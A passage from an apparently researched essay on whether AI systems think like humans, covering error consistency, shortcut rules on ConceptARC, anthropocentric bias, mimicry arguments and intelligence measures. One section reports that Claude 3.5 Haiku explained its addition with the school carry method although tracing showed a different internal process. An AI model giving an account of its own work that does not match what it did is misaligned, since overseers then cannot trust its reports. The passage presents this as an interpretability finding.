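where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. A $\kappa$ of 1 means that the two always succeed and fail on the same items, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance predicts. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check whether two people classify things alike.

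Suppose a person and a model each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their failure rates are identical, but $\kappa$ depends on how many of the errors fall on the same questions:

| Questions both get wrong | Observed agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition. Ten people had seen pictures for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures were line drawings, some were silhouettes, and some combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Sixteen image-recognition networks classified the same pictures.

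People tended to make errors on the same pictures, at a rate well above chance, and the networks' errors overlapped even more. But $\kappa$ between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and for the pictures with conflicting textures. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors. Researchers had promoted one network's design as the best current model of part of the primate visual system, but its errors were much like those of a standard network.

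In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested newer networks and found that the best matched or passed people's accuracy on most sets of distorted images. Their errors still differed from people's, although the difference was often smaller for networks trained on far more images.

### What error consistency can miss

Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar process. To see why they are not sufficient, suppose half the pictures are clear and half are blurred, and two unrelated systems each get 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the blurred ones right, with independent errors within each half. Then $\kappa$ is 0.21, even though the systems have nothing in common except that blur makes pictures harder for both.

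*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares the answers of 32 language models with human labels on three sets of questions about short texts. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 questions in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such question per set. But the paper warns that some questions are harder than others, so the overlap in errors doesn't show where the errors come from.

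Two systems can also share a process without making the same errors. If a system's errors are random slips, two runs of it will fail on different items and have a $\kappa$ of about zero. A low $\kappa$ between a person and a model therefore has to be compared with the $\kappa$ between two people and between two runs of the model. The networks' near-zero results hold up under this comparison, because people agreed with one another on the same pictures.

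The measure also ignores which wrong answer a system gives. Two pupils who both get 36 + 59 wrong count as agreeing, even if one writes 85 and the other 96.

### Recent measurements with language models

In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and AI agents answered questions by searching 800 PDF documents. The agents were language models that could run searches and read pages over many steps. One question asked for a total over six years, which no single document covered. The best agents were about as accurate as the people, but the two groups succeeded on largely different questions, so their similar accuracy is poor evidence of a shared process.

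The record of searches also points to a difference that the final answers alone would not have shown. The agents made up for weak planning by running many searches, and they sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops.

Language models resemble one another much more closely in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses 2,485 pairs of models and estimates that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. When both models were wrong, more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often.

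The agreement expected by chance depends on how tempting each wrong answer is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for this in a set of 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of them and gave the same wrong answer to 10, or 67%, when 31% would be expected by chance. The result is preliminary because the set is small. The paper suggests that the models may have learned the same misconceptions, or that some of the questions may be faulty.

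Many models failing in a human-like way are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

### The right answer from another rule

Two systems can also reach the same correct answers by different processes. ConceptARC is a set of 480 visual puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models, asked them to state the rule in words as well, and compared the results with data from an earlier study of people.

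OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 76% of the puzzles and people did so for 73%, so they look alike by accuracy alone. Beger and colleagues then read the rules and sorted them by whether they used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or were wrong.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person wrote that as the rule. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that takes the numbers that appear least often, sorts them and returns the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and gives the right answer, but it would fail on a row where the middle colour had a different number.

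| | Correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|
| o3 | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 19% |
| People | about 7% |

The models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values, while people's more often mentioned objects and shapes.

The difference between people and models is less certain than it looks in the table. For about 19% of people's correct answers, Beger and colleagues could not classify the rule because it was missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but some probably were. People also saw pictures, while the models saw arrays of numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would use the same shortcuts.

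When the models got pictures instead, their accuracy fell sharply. With the help of short programs, o3 produced the correct grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced the correct grid for 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. A model that fails where people succeed may therefore have found the same rule but been unable to apply it, perhaps because it misread the size of the grid.

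A model's choice of rule also varies from run to run. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, and its three rules fell into the same class in only about 55% of cases. For some puzzles, there may be no single process to compare with the human one.

Another way to check a model's rule is to test the model on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. So one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has found the general rule. The 23% figure doesn't show how many of the rules were wrong, though, because a model with the right rule can still make a mistake on one of the ten grids.

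### How a model adds and how it says it adds

Beger and colleagues found that a model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, and they treat the stated rules as reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. However, a stated rule can match a grid even if the model didn't use that rule to produce it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total. Another worked out the last digit from the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

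The answer and the explanation both match what a person might give, but the process doesn't match the explanation. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by getting sums right during training. The tracing method uses a simplified copy of the model and gives a clear account of only some of the model's answers, so the description of the process is probably incomplete. However, Lindsey and colleagues checked parts of such accounts by changing features in the model and observing the effect on its output.

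The same wrong answer might come from either method. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. A system that gets the last digit right but estimates the total at 88 would also answer 85, the nearest number that ends in 5. Telling them apart takes more sums. The pupil will be wrong only when there is something to carry, and the wrong answers will always be too low. The system could also be wrong on 32 + 46, where there is nothing to carry, and its answers could be ten too high or ten too low.

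People are sometimes wrong about their own methods too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. Most preferred pairs further to the right, but the shoppers said they had chosen for quality and never mentioned position.

This makes it risky to infer different processes from different explanations. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings were often similar to people's, but people justified theirs with facts and experience, while the models used patterns in language. He concludes that the models' reasons "bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

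The justifications are evidence of a difference, but they don't support such a strong conclusion. The model also produced them on request, and they may describe its process no better than Claude's account of how it did addition. Quattrociocchi also relies on the claim that a model only predicts, whereas a person evaluates. This claim treats the way a model was trained as a full description of what it does, which is the redescription fallacy Millière and Buckner warn against.

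### Evidence that would justify the inference

A good case for a shared process would start with matching error patterns. Researchers would give people and a model the same items under the same conditions, then compare which items each missed and which wrong answers each gave. The model's errors should match people's nearly as consistently as two people's errors match each other, and clearly more consistently than those of a simple program that makes random slips more often on harder items. Sharp limits that few processes would produce, like the signature limits in research on infants and monkeys, would be stronger evidence than a gradual decline in accuracy.

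Similar failures would be stronger evidence of similar processes if people and a model also responded to interventions in the same way. If both fail because similar items compete, making the items easier to tell apart should help both, and giving them more time should help less. In a model, researchers can also change the suspected cause directly, as Gong did by removing part of the identity of the competing letters. They can't do this in people, so the comparison has to rely on changes to the task that affect both.

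An intervention can also show that a failure has an ordinary cause. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC from scratch on their puzzles. It solved 18% of the test grids when trained on three examples of each puzzle and 77% when trained on 24, which was more than any of the much larger language models they tested. VARC's original failures were therefore due mostly to a lack of examples, and it would have been a mistake to attribute them to a limit like one found in humans.

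A model's internal representations can suggest that it shares a process with people, but only if there are human data to compare them with. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles as more alike when they require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than when they involve the same concept. They compared sets of three puzzles, two with the same label and one with a different label, and checked whether the matching two were closer together. Guessing would give 50%. In the middle layers, the figure was 73% for operations and 65% for concepts. It is unknown whether people group the puzzles in the same way. It is also unknown whether the model uses this grouping to solve them, because the researchers did not test the effect of changing the representations.

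Finally, researchers would need to control for imitation, by using invented material or testing networks that have never learned from human text. Two such networks are VARC and a second small one that Mondorf and colleagues trained. Both did very badly on puzzles about counting or ordering objects, which were also among the hardest for the language models. Learning from human writing is therefore not needed to explain the language models' difficulty with these puzzles. But a weakness found in such different networks may come from the puzzles themselves, so it is poor evidence of a shared process.

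We can extend the earlier calculation to estimate roughly how much each kind of evidence matters. Suppose that people and a model also respond alike to an intervention, and that we would expect this 70% of the time if they share a process and 20% of the time if they don't. If imitation has been ruled out, the matching error pattern raises the probability of a shared process to 0.75, and the similar response to the intervention raises it to 0.91. If imitation remains possible, the two findings together raise it only to 0.57, which is less than the 0.75 from the error pattern alone when imitation is ruled out.

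## Whether intelligence can be assessed without a human-like process

We can't conclude that a model lacks intelligence just because it solves some kind of problem by a process quite unlike a person's, unless intelligence requires the human process. Different processes can do the same job, as in the two clocks, and we don't say that the clock with the microchip only imitates telling the time.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level from human-like performance. A system is *human-level* at a task if it is at least as accurate as people, and *human-like* if it also reproduces their errors, their uncertainty and the ways they disagree with one another. A system can be human-level at mathematics while using methods no person would use, and one that makes human-like errors may still be less accurate than people.

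The process could still matter to intelligence without being human-like. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Most people would deny that the machine is intelligent, however sensible its replies. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that this objection applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour. But the objection is that the table works nothing out, and a machine could work things out in a way that no person does.

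Behaviour can also rule out a lookup table in practice. A table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, which any phone can store. A table for every pair of 20-digit numbers needs nearly $10^{40}$, far more than all the world's computers could hold. A system that correctly adds randomly chosen 20-digit numbers must therefore be calculating the answers somehow.

### When the test hides an ability

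*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two errors people make when they judge language models by human standards without good reason. One is *auxiliary oversight*, overlooking test conditions that can make a model fail at something it is able to do.

The main example is about grammar. In a sentence such as "the keys that the man by the doors is holding are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" and "doors" are closer. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the people had faced.

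The way a researcher asks a question can also hide a model's ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which is the better English sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often showed a better grasp of grammar in these probabilities than in their answers. Similarly, many people speak a language correctly but struggle with questions about its grammar.

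A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model can repeat part of its internal computation before it answers. It preferred "jars" with only a few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more.

In other cases, one process inside a network gets in the way of another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network could form a general procedure for these sums and still get new ones wrong, because the answers it had memorised interfered. Its score on new sums improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

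The risk in all these examples is that someone defending a model can always blame a failure on some hidden obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf therefore count something as an obstacle only if it lowers performance, which researchers can check by removing it, and is separate from the ability they want to test.

The second condition is harder to apply. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse on letter analogies when the alphabet was in a new order. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. But someone could reasonably say that keeping track of positions is part of solving the analogy, in which case the failure does count against the models.

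Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure counts against an ability only if the lack of that ability best explains the failure. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception and conclude that the error is little evidence of how well the model thinks. The same reasoning applies to the N-back task, which some models failed because they followed the rule for an easier level.

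The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argues for fair comparisons in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), mainly with examples from image recognition. He borrows the idea of a "species-fair" test from research on animals. He says researchers should try to remove differences in how people and machines take a test before concluding that they differ in ability. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

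Firestone discusses an experiment on photographs with small changes that mislead image classifiers. A classifier takes in the whole picture equally sharply, while people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues used classifiers with a retina-like blur to design such changes, and showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes misled people too, though far less reliably than they misled the classifiers. So some of the apparent difference between people and classifiers came from the viewing conditions.

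Animals differ in their senses, so researchers have reason to give each species its own version of a task. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses. A test with pictures would make rats look less capable than they are.

But a fair comparison doesn't answer every question about a system. People who can look at Elsayed's photographs for as long as they like usually identify what they show correctly. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier is safe to use in a car should compare it with a driver who has normal vision and time to look, even if that comparison is unfair.

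### When the model's strategy is not the human one

The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model's strategy can't be general because it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example, and Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a real case. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit, which is not how schools teach addition. A chauvinist would conclude that it can't really add. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether its method works for sums in general. In an earlier version of their paper (2024), they contrast a general method with a table of memorised sums, which would not count as an ability to add because it gives no answer to a new sum.

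Under this standard, the process matters but doesn't have to be human-like. The standard also leaves open whether Claude's method passes. A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to add two-digit numbers, but with six-digit numbers the estimate would have to be very precise or the method would need extra steps. Researchers can find out by testing the model on sums of longer numbers and tracing how it does them.

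A critic might reply that the human process is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and language models learned from what people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they object to treating the features of those abilities as requirements before anyone has studied the model. They think researchers may end up with a list of machine abilities that doesn't match the human list.

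### Whether imitation weakens the evidence

Some sceptics accept that a model performs well but say it merely imitates intelligent people. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro argues that this objection repeats an old mistake about people and animals.

Gilestro's human example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and critics treated her education as a reason to doubt her talent, though white poets had also learned from books and nobody held it against them. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the reasoning, and that nothing in the debate about AI is comparable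 to the wrongs of slavery.

One of his animal examples is a 2017 experiment in which Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. When their turn came, the observers rolled the closest ball, although they had seen the demonstrator roll a more distant one. A bee that only copied would have chosen the same ball as the demonstrator. So researchers can test whether an animal is merely imitating by changing the situation until copying and solving the problem lead to different actions.

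Gilestro doesn't reject all scepticism. He objects to sceptics who can't say what evidence would change their minds. Let $B$ stand for everything we know about a system's behaviour and $M$ for everything we know about its internal workings. Suppose a sceptic says that real intelligence also needs some further quality $X$, which makes no difference to either. Then

$$\frac{P(B, M \mid X)}{P(B, M \mid \text{not } X)} = 1,$$

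and by Bayes' rule the odds that the system has $X$ never change, whatever anyone discovers. A sceptic can avoid this problem by naming a test in advance and agreeing that people and animals who pass it would count as intelligent too.

This is a good objection to denying intelligence on principle, but it doesn't show that models are intelligent. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, especially new ones. Someone who thinks intelligence also requires a connection between words and perception means something more by the term. Gilestro takes this position seriously, provided its defenders say what evidence would show the connection exists.

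Wheatley's critics had no good reason to think her poems came from a different source than other people's. Language models, however, are trained to reproduce human text, so imitation is a serious explanation of what they do.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain why such a history matters, though their argument is about consciousness, not intelligence. In the standard textbook account, viceroy butterflies evolved to look like monarchs because predators avoid monarchs, which are toxic. The colours are therefore a good sign of toxicity in a monarch but not in a viceroy.

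Schwitzgebel and Pober call something a *mimic* if it has a visible feature because that feature resembles one in something else, where an audience takes it as a sign of a further quality. A toy that says "hello" fits this definition. Its makers chose the sound because children hear it as a greeting, but the toy doesn't intend to greet anyone. Language models also fit, since their first stage of training rewards only matching human text, and their developers design them for people who will read the output as meaningful.

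Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a mimic's appearance alone isn't enough to show that it has the quality the appearance normally indicates. In their view, many AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in people, so we can't infer that these systems are conscious just because they show such features. The argument doesn't show that they lack consciousness, because a mimic may have the quality anyway. Schwitzgebel and Pober would give the benefit of the doubt to an alien that behaved the same way, because its behaviour wouldn't come from copying ours.

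They also allow that AI systems may match people in complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals. Their view of consciousness is therefore compatible with Gilestro's view of intelligence.

Their reasoning does carry over to some claims about knowledge. One of their examples is ChatGPT's answer that Sacramento is the capital of California. If people had written that the capital was Fresno, ChatGPT would output Fresno, whatever the truth. But most people who have never been to California would also say Fresno, since they too rely on what others have written, and relying on other people's words doesn't by itself rule out knowledge.

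The ability to solve problems is much harder to fake than a feeling. An actor can look sad without feeling sad, but nobody can keep finding the shortest route through unfamiliar cities without some way of finding routes. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly suggest that having a long-term memory is the obvious way to act reliably as if one had it.

Imitation can even produce an ability. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data contained only these lists and never showed a board, but the researchers could work out where the pieces were from the network's internal numbers. Keeping track of the board apparently helped the network continue the lists. Gilestro acknowledges that a sceptic may see this as a useful aid to prediction rather than as understanding.

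A result is weaker evidence of intelligence if copying could have produced it. For example, a correct answer to the Linda problem is weak evidence of reasoning because many textbooks contain the answer. Gilestro's best example of stronger evidence comes from an AI system that Google's researchers tried on 700 open problems from a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures. The system produced apparently new solutions to five of them. Mathematicians checked the solutions, and the researchers looked for signs that the system had taken them from existing work.

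Developers train models not only to match human text but also to give correct answers and complete tasks. Schwitzgebel and Pober say this means the models are not pure mimics, but they think imitation still explains most of how the models talk.

### The idealised human

Comparisons with people also go wrong when the standard is an idealized person, an error Buckner calls anthropofabulation. This error does the most harm when people have already defined an ability by its human version, because a machine then has to match something few people show in practice.

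Ying and colleagues compared people's answers with the official answers to nine AI tests, on subjects such as social situations, irony and moral judgement. They took 30 questions from each test and gave them to 117 people. On average, people's answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On the test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. People rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the official answer is "unsupportive".

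A model that got every official answer right would therefore be unlike people, and one that answered like a typical person would get a mediocre score, so a perfect score is the wrong definition of human ability. That mediocre score doesn't show that people are bad at these tasks, because many of the questions have no single correct answer, and people answered with sliders instead of picking an option as models usually do.

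Gilestro finds a double standard in the study of news sources that Quattrociocchi described. The six models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while people did no better than chance. Yet the researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as a different way of judging. People who do no better than chance can't set the standard for good judgement. The researchers still had some reason to ask how the models reached their answers, since the models' training data may have included what others had written about the same outlets.

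### Adding up success in every environment

One way to avoid an idealised human is to leave humans out of the definition. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
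- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to get in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

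Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If a test sequence begins 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. We call 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that prefers simple rules does better on average when simple environments have more weight.

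A made-up example with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.2 |

The specialist scores 0.001 and the generalist 0.091, although the specialist is perfect in the most complex environment. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

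Nobody can calculate this number exactly, even for a simple agent. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment. Some shorter programs may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats Legg and Hutter's measure as a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments instead, and replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run.

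*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further objections. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance in them hardly affects its score. The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. If another language made C the 3-bit environment and A the 10-bit one, the specialist would score 0.125 and the generalist 0.041, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages, but seven bits were enough to reverse the order in this example.

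This measure relies on fewer assumptions about evolved minds than most alternatives, since it puts no limits on how the agent works inside. It still keeps some of the analogy, because Legg and Hutter started from definitions of human intelligence and, like animal trainers, use rewards to convey the goal to the agent. The score averages performance over all environments, so two agents with the same score may succeed in entirely different ones. The score alone therefore doesn't predict how either would do in a particular job.

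### Using tests made for people

A test battery gives more detail because it scores several abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. The abilities include reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed, and each counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

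A system with no working memory could in principle score 90%. That would be practically impossible for a person, who needs working memory for reasoning, reading and arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a total score can hide such gaps, and they warn that a long context window can mask a model's inability to store anything permanently.

Batteries of this kind rely heavily on the analogy with people, because the list of abilities comes from studying people. They benefit from it too. Intelligence tests predict how well people will do at school, for example, although the tests contain few of the tasks that pupils have to do there. If two abilities have a correlation of $r$ in some population, and someone scores $z$ standard deviations above average on a test of one, the best linear prediction for the other is

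$$\hat{z} = r z .$$

If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on one should score about one standard deviation above average on the other.

The correlation $r$ between test scores and performance on other tasks depends on the population being tested. Legg and Hutter point out that human tests assume that the person taking them isn't just a collection of programs for answering common test questions. That is safe to assume about a person, or even an ape, but not about a computer. A machine that combined one program for continuing number sequences with another for solving word analogies might earn a respectable IQ score and be useless at anything else. For such machines, $r$ could be close to zero.

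Language models' abilities are less fragmented than that, since their scores on different tests are correlated. But those correlations may not hold for a new kind of system, or for one whose developers trained it on the tests.

### Counting completed tasks

Other measures are based only on what a system gets done, such as whether its program runs or its translation is accurate. METR's time horizon is one such measure. It requires no assumption about the system's process, though it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. This weak form of analogy can mislead, since a thousand long multiplications would take a person days but a calculator program less than a second.

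For someone who wants a system to do exactly the tasks in the test, this is the most direct evidence there is. It is also possible to say how strong the evidence is. If a system completes all of $n$ tasks chosen at random, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below the value of $q$ that satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05,$$

which is roughly $3/n$. After 300 successes in a row, the failure rate is probably below 1%. But this holds only for tasks chosen in the same way, and the calculation gives no limit at all on failures in other tasks.

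A driving test shows how much we normally rely on someone's similarity to other people when we assess their ability. A learner drives for less than an hour, and the examiner may never see her deal with a flooded road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The examiner passes her anyway, because people who can handle ordinary traffic can usually cope with these situations too. A self-driving car should not pass on the same evidence, so its developers have to test it separately in such situations or find some other reason to expect that it will cope.

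Ying and colleagues argue that people find human-like systems easier to predict because they can imagine what such a system will do. Someone who knows a colleague is good at difficult sums will trust her with easy ones, but a language model that is good at difficult sums may still get easy ones wrong.

Knowing how a system works can help people predict where it will fail, even if its process isn't human-like. Someone who knows that a model receives words as tokens can predict that it may have trouble with rhymes, anagrams and crosswords, as well as with counting letters. They can predict this without assuming that the model resembles a person, and without having seen it fail at an anagram.
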